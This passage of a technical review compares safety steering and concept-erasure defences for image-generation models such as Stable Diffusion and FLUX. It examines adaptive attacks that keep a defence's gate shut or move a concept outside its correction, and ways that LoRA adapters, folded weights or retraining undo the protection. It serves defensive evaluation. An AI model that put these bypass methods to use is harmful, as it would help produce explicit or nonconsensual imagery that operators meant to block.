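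PURE needs recordings from several steps. When it used only one, the detector still found the concept in 74.1% of images, compared with 13.9% for the full method. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, CASteer with vectors from the first step alone worked nearly as well as the full version, leaving 10 body parts instead of 7. This is probably because CASteer subtracts matched pairs of prompts, which isolates even a faint early signal. PURE keeps the strongest directions of any kind, and early in the process these may be mostly the same for Pikachu as for Mario, so E leaves them unchanged.

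The prompts for testing PURE came from HUB, a benchmark that Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*. A language model wrote about 10,000 varied prompts for each concept by combining attributes associated with it. HUB also has 1,000 prompts per concept that an automated search optimised to resemble the concept's name in CLIP's text space, without targeting any particular defence.

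An expanded version of the PURE paper, which renames the method CASE, also tests AdaVD, the value-vector steering method from Section 2. The table gives the share of images in which a detector still found the concept. Except for nudity, each figure is an average over three concepts.

| Concepts | Prompts | No defence | AdaVD | PURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists | Varied | 65.5% | 34.7% | 20.7% |
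| Artists | Optimised | 55.5% | 52.3% | 17.4% |
| Characters | Varied | 85.5% | 3.7% | 7.7% |
| Characters | Optimised | 42.5% | 34.1% | 11.4% |
| Celebrities | Varied | 68.5% | 0.0% | 10.2% |
| Celebrities | Optimised | 45.0% | 41.6% | 4.4% |
| Nudity | Varied | 37.7% | 38.2% | 1.6% |
| Nudity | Optimised | 73.1% | 70.1% | 2.7% |

The nudity figures depend heavily on the measure. Another version of the paper used Q16 to detect nudity, and there PURE lowered the share on varied prompts only from 51.5% to 35.2%. The scores for image quality and for preserving other concepts are identical in the two versions, so they probably tested the same edited model with different detectors. If so, some of the images that Q16 flagged after CASteer's steering may also be due to the choice of detector.

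PURE's nudity result also came with a drop in the share of images that correctly showed nearby harmless concepts, from 60.9% to 40.2%. The researchers had no list of similar concepts to protect in this case.

Moon and colleagues argue that text-based edits fail when a prompt evokes a concept without naming it. Their comparison of their own method, PURE, with CURE fits this argument. CURE uses much the same formula but takes its directions from the text encoder, and on varied prompts it left characters in 46.3% of images, six times as many as PURE. But UCE, another text-based edit, left them in only 1.1%, although it damaged similar characters more. The printed sample prompts name the character. If most of the other prompts do too, a text-based edit has a good chance of working on them, and the results don't show how either approach would handle a prompt with no name.

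AdaVD's results fit the narrow gate described in Section 2. On varied prompts, it completely blocked celebrities, whom the prompts probably named, but had no effect on nudity, which prompts often only imply. On optimised prompts, it had little effect on any group, while PURE, which applies its edit to every prompt without a gate, was much more effective.

Low figures on optimised prompts can be misleading when the prompts are weak. The optimised prompts for Buzz Lightyear produced him in only 4.2% of images even with no defence, so they barely test one. The prompts for Elon Musk were much stronger, producing him in 68.8% of images with no defence. With AdaVD running, he appeared in none of the images from varied prompts but still in 66.7% of those from optimised prompts, even though the search that produced them used no knowledge of AdaVD.

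## What happens when prompts are tuned against the defence?

An *adaptive attack* is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets, as a determined attacker's would be. Many papers on concept erasure don't test against one. In *DSS*, Gong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) introduce a steering method called Dynamic Semantic Steering and test it at three levels: ordinary prompts, public attacks, and attacks aimed at the method's own parts.

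### Steering toward a safe neighbour

CASteer and AdaVD push activations away from a concept. DSS also chooses where they should go, and it prepares for this before any user sends a prompt:

1. A language model writes 256 descriptions of the unwanted concept, and the image model's text encoder turns each into a vector.
2. DSS finds the point where these vectors lie most densely and moves outward from it until the density levels off.
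3. From a pool of ordinary photo captions that don't contain the concept, it retrieves those closest to that outer point. These captions are the *anchors*.

For nudity, the anchors include captions about a young woman walking by the sea and a man on a park bench. The aim is to turn a nude figure into a clothed one in much the same scene.

During generation, a gate decides whether to intervene. It reads the first cross-attention layer in the middle of the U-Net. Let f be that layer's activation for the current prompt, C_S the average activation over the 256 descriptions, and C_B the average over the anchors. The score is

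S = max(0, cos(f, C_S)) / [max(0, cos(f, C_S)) + max(0, cos(f, C_B))]

The full formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero. An activation that resembles both averages equally scores 0.5, and one with cosines of 0.8 and 0.4 scores 0.67. DSS sets the threshold halfway between the highest anchor score and the lowest description score. By default, it intervenes at four of the 50 denoising steps, and only if the score is above the threshold.

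Gong and colleagues tested the gate on misleadingly worded prompts. Some contained alarming words but produced harmless pictures, and others sounded harmless but produced the unwanted concept. Given one prompt of each kind, the gate's score ranked them correctly 99.7% of the time, while scores based on the text alone overlapped heavily for the two kinds. This is good evidence for reading activations instead of words, but nobody had tuned these prompts to fool the gate.

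If the gate opens, DSS shifts the activation along the line from C_S to Ĉ_B, a weighted average of the anchors that favours those most similar to the current prompt. It chooses the shift that minimises

‖f′ − Ĉ_B‖² + λ‖f′ − f‖²

The first term pulls the activation toward the anchors, and the second penalises changing it. If u is the unit vector pointing from Ĉ_B to C_S, the solution simplifies to

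f′ = f − ⟨f − Ĉ_B, u⟩u / (1 + λ)

If Ĉ_B = (1, 0), C_S = (5, 0) and f = (3, 4), the result is (1, 4) with λ = 0 and (2, 4) with λ = 1.

DSS uses CASteer's subtraction with two changes. It measures the concept from the anchors instead of from zero, which avoids the problem in Section 2 of a raw dot product that is negative even when the concept is present. Its strength, 1/(1 + λ), never exceeds 1, whereas CASteer normally uses 2. Both methods fail to remove any part of the concept at right angles to u, which is why the second number in the example stays at 4 whatever λ is.

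DSS applies the same correction to the cross-attention activations and the text embeddings, so it is only partly attention steering. On ordinary nudity prompts, correcting only the cross-attention activations let 16.7% of images through, correcting only the text embeddings let 9.4% through, and correcting both let none through. The results below are for the combination, and attention steering alone would probably do worse.

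### What the attacker may know and do

In the threat model, the attacker knows which diffusion model is running, how DSS works, the gate's formula and threshold, and the rules for choosing anchors and calculating the correction. The attacker may send any number of prompts and optimise either the prompt text or the raw text vectors, but can't change the model's weights, the threshold, the anchors or the code.

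On the scale of access in Section 1, this attacker can type prompts or supply embeddings, but also has inside knowledge of the system. This is plausible for Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download and study, but less so for a hosted service that keeps its settings secret. Many services also accept only typed prompts. The paper doesn't report results for text and embeddings separately, so its rates may be too high for those services.

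### Fixed prompts and tuned prompts

At the second level, Gong and colleagues first tested every defence on the same prompts. These came from Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion, two public sources of adversarial prompts, and from NSFW-200, a set of 200 unoptimised explicit prompts. They then ran three public attacks against each defence separately, so that each faced prompts made for it. The table gives the share of Stable Diffusion 1.4 images in which a detector still found sexual content or nudity.

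| Prompts | Made for each defence? | No defence | AdaVD | DSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell | No | 97.0% | 34.0% | 2.5% |
| MMA-Diffusion | No | 93.6% | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| NSFW-200, as written | No | 95.8% | 9.5% | 2.8% |
| NSFW-200, reworked | Yes | n/a | 51.5% | 17.5% |
| Nudity, second attack | Yes | n/a | 41.5% | 13.0% |
| Nudity, third attack | Yes | n/a | 55.0% | 19.5% |

The two NSFW-200 rows are the most directly comparable because both start from the same 200 prompts. Tuning the prompts raised the rate about fivefold for AdaVD and sixfold for DSS. A defence that looks nearly perfect on fixed prompts can still fail on one image in six when prompts are tuned against it.

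Testing only with fixed prompts can also hide differences between defences. On NSFW-200 as written, DSS let through 2.8% and a prompt filter called SafeGuider let through 3.5%. After tuning, SafeGuider let through 36.3%, twice as much as DSS.

Results for the other concepts varied more. Under two of the attacks, prompts tuned against DSS produced weapons in 31.5% and 39.0% of images and Van Gogh's style in 8.5% and 13.0%. In the same four tests, the success rates against AdaVD were 49.0% to 60.5%. DSS did better on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where tuned prompts for nudity and sexual content succeeded 8.0% to 13.0% of the time, compared with more than 92% on the unprotected model.

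### Attacks on the gate and on the correction

The public attacks adjust a prompt based on whether it works, without using knowledge of how DSS is built. For the third level, Gong and colleagues wrote three attacks that use this knowledge. One is meant to keep the gate from triggering a correction, another to move the concept to where the correction doesn't affect it, and the third to do both. Gong and colleagues sort the successes into *missed* images, where the gate never triggered a correction, and *uncorrected* images, where DSS intervened but the concept remained.

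| Concept | Target of the attack | Got through | Missed | Uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | Gate | 17.5% | 10.0% | 7.5% |
| Sexual content | Correction | 25.5% | 2.0% | 23.5% |
| Sexual content | Both | 23.0% | 7.0% | 16.0% |
| Weapons | Gate | 30.0% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| Weapons | Correction | 43.5% | 3.5% | 40.0% |
| Weapons | Both | 38.5% | 12.5% | 26.0% |
| Van Gogh | Gate | 13.5% | 12.0% | 1.5% |
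| Van Gogh | Correction | 18.0% | 2.0% | 16.0% |
| Van Gogh | Both | 25.5% | 11.0% | 14.5% |

On the unprotected model, these prompts produced the concept in 93.5% to 100% of images, so DSS still blocked the concept in most of the images that would otherwise have shown it.

The gate worked fairly well even against prompts designed to keep it shut. A missed image is one where the gate stayed shut and the concept appeared, so the miss rate excludes images where the gate stayed shut but the prompt failed to produce the concept. For sexual content, the gate-focused prompts failed on the unprotected model only 6.5% of the time. If both runs used the same random seeds, the gate stayed shut for at most 16.5% of images (the 10.0% missed plus the 6.5%) and opened for at least 83.5%.

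The correction was the weaker part. When the attack on sexual content targeted the correction, the gate, by the same reasoning, opened for at least 94% of the images, yet about a quarter of those images still showed sexual content. For weapons, about two fifths of the images still showed the concept. This is the second failure described in Section 2, in which the defence subtracts in the wrong direction.

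However, the gate may account for some of the uncorrected images. DSS intervenes at only four steps, and if a prompt passes the gate at the first step but not at a later one, the correction comes too late and the image might still count as uncorrected.

### Why the choice of anchor matters

To find out how much the anchors contribute, Gong and colleagues replaced them with a single generic safe anchor and repeated the attack on the correction, keeping the gate, threshold, correction strength, prompts and random seeds the same. They also measured how much of the target-related activation lay outside the correction's direction, where the correction has no effect.

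| Concept | Got through, generic anchor | Outside the direction | Got through, retrieved anchors | Outside the direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 84.0% | 0.93 | 25.5% | 0.44 |
| Weapons | 89.5% | 0.91 | 43.5% | 0.79 |
| Van Gogh | 76.0% | 0.87 | 18.0% | 0.46 |

With the generic anchor, DSS let through 83.2% of the attack prompts on average, compared with 29.0% with the retrieved anchors. The rates with retrieved anchors exactly match those in the earlier test, so the attack had apparently tuned these prompts against the retrieved anchors. The generic anchor failed on prompts made for a different target, and an attack tuned against it might succeed even more often.

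The measurements fit the geometry in Section 2. If the paper's measure is the sine of the angle between the concept and the correction, 0.93 corresponds to 68 degrees and 0.44 to 26 degrees. Even a full-strength correction would leave 86% of the concept along its own direction at 68 degrees, but only 19% at 26 degrees. Weapons fall in between, at 52 degrees and 62%, which may be why they were the hardest concept to block with retrieved anchors. One of the five example anchors for weapons is a caption about a man cutting something with a knife, so the "safe" end of the line may be close to a weapon.

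The anchor weights change only mildly with the prompt, although the paper calls the anchors prompt-adaptive. Each anchor's weight is proportional to e raised to its cosine with the current activation, so two anchors with cosines of 0.9 and 0.5 get 60% and 40% of the weight. Most of the benefit therefore probably comes from retrieving anchors near the concept, rather than from reweighting them for each prompt.

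Tests with ordinary prompts would hardly have revealed this. In another experiment, apparently with ordinary prompts, Gong and colleagues replaced every retrieved anchor with an unrelated caption, and DSS still let through only 5.6%. A poor correction direction can work well enough on prompts that express the concept in the usual way but fail badly on prompts tuned against the defence.

### Why these rates are lower bounds

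The combined attack on the gate and the correction did worse than the attack on the correction alone for sexual content (23.0% against 25.5%) and weapons (38.5% against 43.5%). With an exhaustive search, it would have done at least as well as either attack alone, because an attacker who can target both parts can always ignore one. The combined attack therefore missed prompts that worked. For Van Gogh, it did better than the attack on the correction (25.5% against 18.0%), so there the attack on the correction missed prompts that worked.

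All three attacks had the same limited budget, and pursuing two goals at once probably used it less efficiently. The differences may also be partly due to chance. Every rate in these tests is a multiple of half a percent, which suggests about 200 images per test. If so, the gap for sexual content is only five images.

Another comparison supports the same conclusion. The researchers built their attacks by extending a public attack that used no knowledge of the gate and had reached 19.5% for nudity and 39.0% for weapons. The version that targeted the gate reached only 17.5% and 30.0%. Knowing about the gate can't make the best available prompt worse, so the search must have missed better prompts.

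The figures are best read as lower bounds on what an attacker with this access could achieve. They also measure success per image, so someone who can try repeatedly has a better chance of succeeding at least once (Section 8).

### How weak is AdaVD?

Papers disagree widely about AdaVD's resistance to adversarial prompts. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (Saha, Anguluri and Gaur, 2026) reports that it let through 2.1% of nudity on direct prompts but between 70.4% and 86.3% under attack. *ActErase* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found that AdaVD had almost no effect.

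| Tested by | Attack on nudity or sexual content | No defence | AdaVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | MMA-Diffusion, fixed prompts | 93.6% | 14.1% |
| Sun and colleagues | MMA-Diffusion, fixed prompts | 100% by definition | 99.3% |
| Gong and colleagues | Ring-A-Bell | 97.0% | 34.0% |
| Saha and colleagues | Ring-A-Bell | 89.9% | 70.4% |
| Sun and colleagues | Ring-A-Bell, three sets | 100% by definition | 98.9% to 100% |
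| Saha and colleagues | Optimised text, white-box | 82.2% | 71.9% |
| Saha and colleagues | Optimised embeddings, white-box | 84.9% | 86.3% |

Sun and colleagues divide the number of images with nudity after erasure by the number before it, so their undefended model always scores 100%. This alone can't explain a gap between 14.1% and 99.3%. More likely, their copy of AdaVD wasn't working properly. It lowered the CLIP score on ordinary captions from 31.4 to 15.0, compared with a drop from 31.4 to 30.8 in the tests by Saha and colleagues.

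A third paper supports this reading. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), several of whom helped develop AdaVD, extend the method in *Uni-AdaVD*. In their tests, AdaVD cut nudity detections on I2P from 406 to 95, while Sun and colleagues saw a drop only from 665 to 582.

The gap between 34.0% and 70.4% on Ring-A-Bell is harder to explain. Gong and colleagues used Q16, while Saha and colleagues used the narrower NudeNet, and the prompts may have differed too. But even without the results from *ActErase*, AdaVD let through at least 41.5% in every test where the attack optimised inputs against it. It did no better than an undefended model against optimised embeddings.

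Zhou and colleagues suggest why nudity is especially hard for AdaVD. They blanked out the values of different tokens in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Blanking the words of the prompt removed Snoopy, but nudity was removed more effectively by blanking the end-of-text tokens after the words, where the encoder gathers the meaning of the whole prompt. AdaVD builds its target from the last token of the concept's name, so it was probably using a poor direction for nudity. Uni-AdaVD averages the tokens from the last word to the end of the text and sets a separate gate threshold for each layer. Together, these changes reduced the detections from 95 to 26.

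AdaVD's high failure rates are therefore partly due to a badly chosen target and don't put a ceiling on what value steering can do.

### More directions, sparser weights, other layers

Saha and colleagues address the problem of direction by removing many directions at once. Their method, PARSE, also works on cross-attention values. It searches the text encoder's vocabulary for tokens that steer the model the same way as the target concept and removes their directions, except for any part shared with concepts the model should keep. It then looks for inputs that still bring the target concept back and removes their directions too, for up to five rounds.

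For nudity under Ring-A-Bell, AdaVD's single direction let through 70.4% of attacks. PARSE let through 20.0% before the extra rounds and 2.7% after them. Under the attack with optimised embeddings, AdaVD let through 86.3%, and PARSE let through 24.0% before the extra rounds and 3.4% after them. Switching to PARSE and adding the extra rounds each cut the rate substantially, which supports the idea that much of AdaVD's weakness comes from covering too few directions.

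The embedding attack and a second attack, which optimises text, are both white-box, so they are stricter tests than fixed prompts. PARSE let through 5.4% under the text attack. It has a partial advantage in the embedding test because its extra rounds prepare it for the same general kind of input. An attacker who knew which directions PARSE deliberately keeps might do better, but the paper doesn't test this.

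*EMPTY SPACE* (Novello and Tonello, 2026) presents SPACE, a method that permanently edits the weights that produce cross-attention keys and values. It isn't steering, but it is relevant here because it acts on the same layers as attention steering. SPACE redirects the unwanted concept to a harmless one while a penalty pushes most of the edited weights to exactly zero, on the theory that a concept is easier to remove when fewer weights encode it.

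On Stable Diffusion 1.5, a stronger setting improved SPACE much more on ordinary prompts than on adversarial ones:

| Prompts | No defence | SPACE, medium | SPACE, strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| I2P nudity prompts | 66.9% | 21.1% | 2.8% |
| MMA-Diffusion, adversarial | 71.6% | 14.1% | 6.3% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 98.2% | 27.7% | 24.5% |

The stronger setting nearly eliminated failures on I2P but barely changed the result on Ring-A-Bell. Novello and Tonello took all the prompts from existing benchmarks, so even the 24.5% result comes from prompts that weren't tuned against SPACE.

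ActErase has the lowest reported rates, averaging 0.60% over I2P and six sets of adversarial prompts. It changes activations in the feed-forward layers, which process each image patch separately after attention has mixed in information from elsewhere. Sun and colleagues compare activations from paired safe and unsafe prompts to find the entries that respond more to the unsafe ones. At every denoising step, they replace those entries with averages from the safe prompts.

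Overwriting may have an advantage over subtraction. A prompt can't hide the concept in an overwritten entry, because the new value doesn't depend on the prompt. There is also no gate that a prompt could keep shut. An attacker would have to convey the concept through the entries that ActErase doesn't change. It is unclear whether this is possible, because the MMA-Diffusion and Ring-A-Bell prompts were fixed sets, and the paper doesn't say whether the other attacks generated new prompts against ActErase.

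Sun and colleagues also applied the same overwriting to cross-attention. On I2P, this left 206 exposed body parts, compared with 6 for the feed-forward version and 665 with no defence. Attention may be a worse place to overwrite activations, or the settings, which were identical for both versions, may suit feed-forward layers better.

There is less evidence for newer models with joint attention. Gong and colleagues ran DSS on FLUX schnell, where it lowered the nudity rate from 64.4% to 7.2%, but they report no attacks tuned against that version.

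## Can an adapter undo or route around the intervention?

The tuned prompts in Section 4 did not change the model's weights, and Gong and colleagues' threat model did not allow an attacker to change them. A user who can load a LoRA has more options, because the adapter changes the same activations that steering measures and corrects.

### What a LoRA does to a steering vector

Suppose a LoRA alters W, the last matrix in a cross-attention layer. For an input z, the layer now returns

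(W + αBA)z = Wz + αB(Az)

The first term is what the base model would have produced, and the second is the adapter's contribution. A determines which inputs the adapter responds to. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (Qiu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an input at right angles to all of the update's input directions gets no response. B determines which directions the contribution can take, because the contribution is always a mix of B's columns.

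CASteer's vector s comes from the base model, so B's columns need not line up with it. For example, when s = (1, 0) and β = 1, CASteer removes all of an adapter's addition of (3, 0) to a patch. If the adapter adds (0, 3) instead, the dot product with s doesn't change, so all of the addition stays. An addition of (3, 3) lies at 45 degrees to s, and half of it stays, by the calculation in Section 2.

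Which case is typical depends on the adapter's training. Someone who trains it on pictures alone has no reason to avoid s, and the easiest way to bring nudity back may be to strengthen the direction that the base model already uses for it. Steering that runs after the adapter would then remove most of what the adapter adds. Training with CASteer switched on would probably produce a different result, because only contributions that survive the subtraction would reduce the training error. Gaintseva and colleagues don't report a test against either kind of adapter.

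Which part of the network the adapter changes also matters. If it changes the text encoder or the value matrices, the effect passes through the cross-attention output, where CASteer can act on it. If it changes a feed-forward layer, which CASteer doesn't read, it can turn ordinary features of a person into nude ones after cross-attention.

Folding the steering into the weights (Section 2) creates a further problem, which depends on the order of operations. With live steering, the layer computes

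(I − βssᵀ)(W + αBA)z

If a user loads the adapter onto a model that already has the steering folded in, the layer computes

((I − βssᵀ)W + αBA)z

In the second version, the adapter's contribution skips the correction, even if it lies along s. An operator can avoid this by merging the adapter before folding in the steering. The problem is limited to adapters on this matrix. A LoRA on the keys or values acts earlier in the layer, so its effect still passes through the correction.

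### Introspective attention modulation

Azam and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on adapters, having tested attention steering on FLUX.1-dev with an unsafe LoRA loaded. Their method, introspective attention modulation, changes the attention weights but not the values.

It first needs a detector for each attention head. (A head is one of several attention calculations that a layer runs in parallel, each with its own matrices.) The researchers record attention maps for examples labelled safe or unsafe and fit a logistic regression to each head's maps. The regression gives every cell of the map a weight, which is positive where strong attention is associated with unsafe images, and a penalty pushes most of the weights to zero. These weights form a template U. The head's unsafe score for a new map φ, written ⟨φ, U⟩, is the sum of the map's cells, each multiplied by its weight in U.

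Each denoising step then goes as follows:

1. The network runs once on the current latent and prompt, and the method records every head's attention map, Φ.
2. The method searches for new maps φ that minimise the following loss, summed over all layers and heads:

   L(φ) = ‖φ − Φ_safe‖² + λ⟨φ, U⟩ + (1/η) KL(φ ‖ Φ)

3. The network runs again on the same latent, with φ in place of its own attention.
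4. The sampler uses the velocity from the second run to update the latent.

The first term, coherence, pulls the maps toward a safe reference, Φ_safe, so that the picture still matches the prompt. The second lowers the unsafe score, with λ = 1.5 in the main tests. The third uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, to keep the new maps close to the originals. In practice, the search takes five small gradient steps that follow only the first two terms. Azam and colleagues rely on starting from Φ and taking small steps, instead of the third term, to keep the new maps close to the originals.

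Here is one such step for a single patch and three tokens. The patch's weights for the tokens are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the safe reference is 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and U is 1 for the first token, the suspicious one, and 0 for the others. With a step size of 0.1, the coherence term lowers the first weight by 0.08 and raises the other two by 0.04 each, and the safety term lowers the first by another 0.15. The resulting weights are 0.37, 0.34 and 0.14, which become 44%, 40% and 16% when rescaled to add up to 100%. The suspicious token's weight has fallen by about a quarter.

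The paper specifies a softmax for the rescaling. Read literally, this means applying it to finished weights, which would turn 0.37, 0.34 and 0.14 into 0.36, 0.35 and 0.29. Five rounds would leave almost no difference between the tokens. But the match between text and picture hardly changed in the tests, so the code probably applies the softmax to raw scores instead.

The second run at least doubles the computation, to 56 network runs for a 28-step image.

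Two features of the design may limit how well it counters an adapter. A LoRA can change the values as well as the attention weights. If it makes the value of "person" encode nudity, moving attention to other words helps only if their values don't encode it too, because each patch's attention weights must still add up to 1. The templates are also tied to positions. Each cell of the map shows how strongly a patch attends to, say, the fifth token, but not what that token means. So, as the formula stands, a template learned from prompts with the revealing word in one position wouldn't fit a prompt with that word elsewhere. Attention between image patches may follow more regular patterns, since people are often near the middle of pictures.

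### One adapter and no control

Azam and colleagues tested three strengths. The table gives the share of images in which NudeNet detected nudity and each setting's "introspection ratio", which is meant to show how strongly the method intervened. SneakyPrompt is a set of adversarial prompts designed to get past safety filters.

| Setting | Introspection ratio | I2P | SneakyPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|
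| No defence | n/a | 56.3% | 81.5% |
| Light | 0.50 | 53.3% | 80.0% |
| Moderate | 0.40 | 45.5% | 78.0% |
| Strong | 0.25 | 39.6% | 70.5% |

The strongest setting lowered the rate by 30% on I2P and 13% on SneakyPrompt. A second detector, the vision-language model Qwen-VL, flagged fewer images in every case. Its rate fell from 8.1% to 1.7% on I2P and from 60% to 48% on SneakyPrompt (Section 7 discusses disagreement between detectors). Qwen-VL's I2P percentages correspond to 75 and 16 images, which implies a total of about 930 images, although I2P has 4,703 prompts.

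The method did better than five others that the researchers ran on the same model. Those five left nudity in 47.2% to 59.4% of I2P images. On SneakyPrompt, the best of them was only two percentage points behind, at 72.5%. That gap would be four prompts if the test used 200, which is consistent with all the SneakyPrompt rates being multiples of 0.5%.

In their abstract, Azam and colleagues credit the method with "intrinsic robustness". That claim is hard to reconcile with a SneakyPrompt test in which seven in ten images still contained nudity. They are more cautious when discussing limitations, where they accept that an adaptive attacker might learn the attention patterns and exploit the classifiers' blind spots, and leave further work on adversarial robustness for later. The SneakyPrompt prompts target safety filters in general, so the tests don't include an attack designed for this method.

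The evidence about adapters is weaker than the benchmark results suggest. The main tests used only one LoRA. The researchers trained the regressions on examples separate from the benchmarks, but they don't state whether the LoRA was loaded when they recorded the attention maps. If it was, the templates may fail with other adapters. The result would be stronger if the LoRA was not loaded, because the templates would then have worked on a model they weren't fitted to.

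The paper also gives no nudity rate for FLUX.1-dev without the adapter, so we can't tell how much of the adapter's effect the steering cancelled. If plain FLUX produced nudity in 35% of the I2P images, the drop from 56.3% to 39.6% would cancel most of that effect, but if the rate were 10%, most of it would remain.

Azam and colleagues write only that the safe reference is readily available from the base model. If they mean running FLUX on the same prompt without the adapter, the defender needs a clean copy of the model and a third run at every step. A host with a clean copy could serve it instead of the adapted model.

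The introspection ratios in the table contradict the paper's own definition:

ratio = 1 − ‖φ − Φ_safe‖ / ‖Φ − Φ_safe‖

If the original map is 4 units from the safe reference and the new one is 3 units away, the ratio is 0.25. If the new map is 2 units away, the ratio is 0.5. A higher ratio should therefore mean a stronger correction, as Azam and colleagues say, but their strongest setting has the lowest ratio. Nudity falls steadily from "light" to "strong", so the labels are probably right and the ratios wrong. The reported ratios may give the share of the distance that remains, in which case the strong setting removed 75% of it. This doesn't change the nudity rates, but it makes the strength of the intervention impossible to judge from the table.

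### Do steering vectors survive a change of weights?

Gaintseva and colleagues provide more encouraging evidence, although they collected it for a different purpose. They took their SDXL vectors from SDXL-Turbo (Section 2), whose weights differ from SDXL's because its developers retrained it to produce an image in one to four steps. Those vectors reduced the number of exposed body parts from 282 to 26 (Section 3). On SANA, vectors measured on a faster version, SANA-Sprint, reduced the number from 91 to 2.

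The borrowed vectors worked less consistently on artistic styles. On SDXL, GPT-4o recognised Van Gogh's style in 95% of the images made with his name in the prompt without steering, and in none when the borrowed vectors were applied without clipping. On SANA, the recognition rate for the contemporary artist Kelly McKernan's style fell only from 70% to 30% with clipping and to 40% without.

Azam and colleagues show something similar for attention maps. They applied their method without retraining to four versions of FLUX.1 (dev, schnell, Kontext and Krea), and the sample pictures look safe in all four. They report no rates for this comparison.

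A concept's direction can therefore survive substantial retraining. However, SDXL-Turbo was trained to reproduce the original model's pictures in fewer steps, which favors keeping concept directions the same, and unsafe adapters aren't trained for that purpose. Gaintseva and colleagues also don't compare the transferred vectors with vectors measured on SDXL itself, so the transfer may account for some of the 26 remaining detections.

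An operator who has the adapter can load it and measure s again instead of relying on transfer. For nudity, running the 210 prompt pairs through SDXL-Turbo took 28 minutes on one GPU, and a model that needs 30 steps per image would take considerably longer. The new vectors would reflect whatever the adapter adds in response to those prompts. They would not reflect what an adapter adds only in response to a special trigger word, because the example prompts don't contain that word.

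### Pictures as prompts

Image-prompt adapters like IP-Adapter use extra attention layers to add an image term to the text term (Section 1). AdaVD corrects only the text tokens' values, so it leaves the image term unchanged. CASteer would correct both terms if the adapter adds the image term before CASteer acts.

Chen, Dong and Xie (2025), in *Mind the Trojan Horse*, found that the concept-erasure methods they tested, none of them attention steering, mostly weakened as users gave the image prompt more weight. A defence that corrects only the text term would probably weaken too, because raising the weight multiplies the image term, which the defence leaves unchanged. CASteer's subtraction grows with the activation, so it would partly offset a higher weight. If the image expresses the concept at 60 degrees to the steering vector s, β = 2 removes half of it at any weight, but the remaining half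 still doubles when the weight doubles. The fit may also be worse than 60 degrees, because s is computed from pairs of written prompts.

### Retraining, and leaving the steering out

*Concept Score Relearning* (Tae, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) retrained FLUX models after weight-based erasure of nudity, raising the average nudity rate from 7.60% to 50.47%.

Live attention steering leaves the concept in the model's weights, so an adapter doesn't need to relearn it, and anyone who runs the model can delete the steering code (Section 1). If the operator has folded CASteer into the weights, a user can go back to the original weights, which are public for every model that Gaintseva and colleagues tested. Improving the vectors or the gate prevents neither bypass. An adapter is worth using only when someone else runs the model and keeps the steering on.

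### Making a model hard to adapt

For people who download the weights, the developer's only chance to act is before release. Zheng and Yeh (2023), in *IMMA*, proposed "immunising" a model so that later fine-tuning on a chosen concept fails. Their procedure repeats three steps:

1. Take one training step on pictures of the unwanted concept, as somebody making an adapter would.
2. Measure the adapted model's error on another sample of such pictures.
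3. Change the model's own cross-attention weights to make this error larger.

With θ for the model's weights, φ for the weights that the adaptation trains and L for the training error, the aim is

max over θ of L(θ, φ\*), where φ\* = the φ that minimises L(θ, φ)

The attacker solves the inner problem, and the defender solves the outer one by looking for a starting point from which the attacker's training goes badly.

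Zheng and Yeh tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ten kinds of object. They started with models from which ESD, an earlier fine-tuning method, had each erased one object. A classifier recognised the erased object in 1.3% of images on average. A short round of LoRA training raised this to 45.5%, but only to 2.2% if they had immunised the model first. For parachutes, the rate after LoRA training was 91.0% without immunisation and zero with it.

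Immunisation also reduced recognition of the nine objects that should have stayed intact, from 70.6% to 49.3% on average, and from 63.8% to 25.5% in the model immunised against garbage trucks. After LoRA training on nudity, the ordinary erased model still produced about 60% fewer nudity detections than the original Stable Diffusion, and the immunised one about 80% fewer. Immunisation therefore halved the amount of nudity that came back, whereas for most objects it prevented nearly all of the return.

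The protection also depended on the training method. Against DreamBooth, which fine-tunes a model on a few pictures of one subject, immunisation reduced similarity to the target by an average of only 2.3% on a CLIP-based measure. For two of the ten subjects, a chair and a lighthouse, the immunised model came closer to the target than the untreated model did. The main experiments also immunise against only one concept at a time, while a developer would want to block many.

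IMMA impairs both safe concepts and harmless fine-tuning, and *GIFT* (2025) introduced a version meant to preserve them. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (November 2026) tested IMMA and a newer method, CLAMP, with LoRA fine-tuning on five artists' styles and concluded that immunization cannot reliably prevent harmful adaptation.

Immunisation could still make an adapter harder to make. A developer who combines IMMA with CASteer should measure the steering vectors after immunising the model, because IMMA changes the cross-attention weights that produce the activations.

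### Screening adapters before anyone loads them

A hosted service has more options, because an adapter has no effect until it reaches the host. Qiu and colleagues note that model-sharing platforms rely mainly on what uploaders disclose, such as descriptions, tags and sample images. They cite a study of 221,304 items on the platform CivitAI, 15.27% of which were flagged as targeting real people. An uploader can hide an adapter's purpose by leaving it out of the description.

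The screening method SCOPE needs only the adapter and its base model. It finds the strongest input directions in the LoRA's update and looks for prompts whose text activations line up with them, without generating any images. It then generates images for a shortlist of prompts, with and without the adapter, starting from the same noise. The best prompt is one whose images differ clearly from the base model's and resemble those from the other shortlisted prompts. A moderator can see from that prompt's images what the adapter is for.

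Qiu and colleagues tested whether SCOPE had found the right concept by checking each adapter's images against its true concept and one wrong one. SCOPE was 98.0% accurate, compared with 95.1% for the better of two methods that are given the concept in advance. The published rates are consistent with a test of 51 adapters in which SCOPE made two mistakes, one miss and one false alarm.

False alarms would matter more on a real platform. If one upload in 100 contained a particular banned concept and the error rates stayed the same, about two thirds of the alarms would be false, and a person would have to review the alarms. This estimate is very uncertain because it is based on a single false alarm. The test adapters were for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL and covered real and invented people, anime characters and artistic styles, so the result may not apply to nudity or to FLUX.

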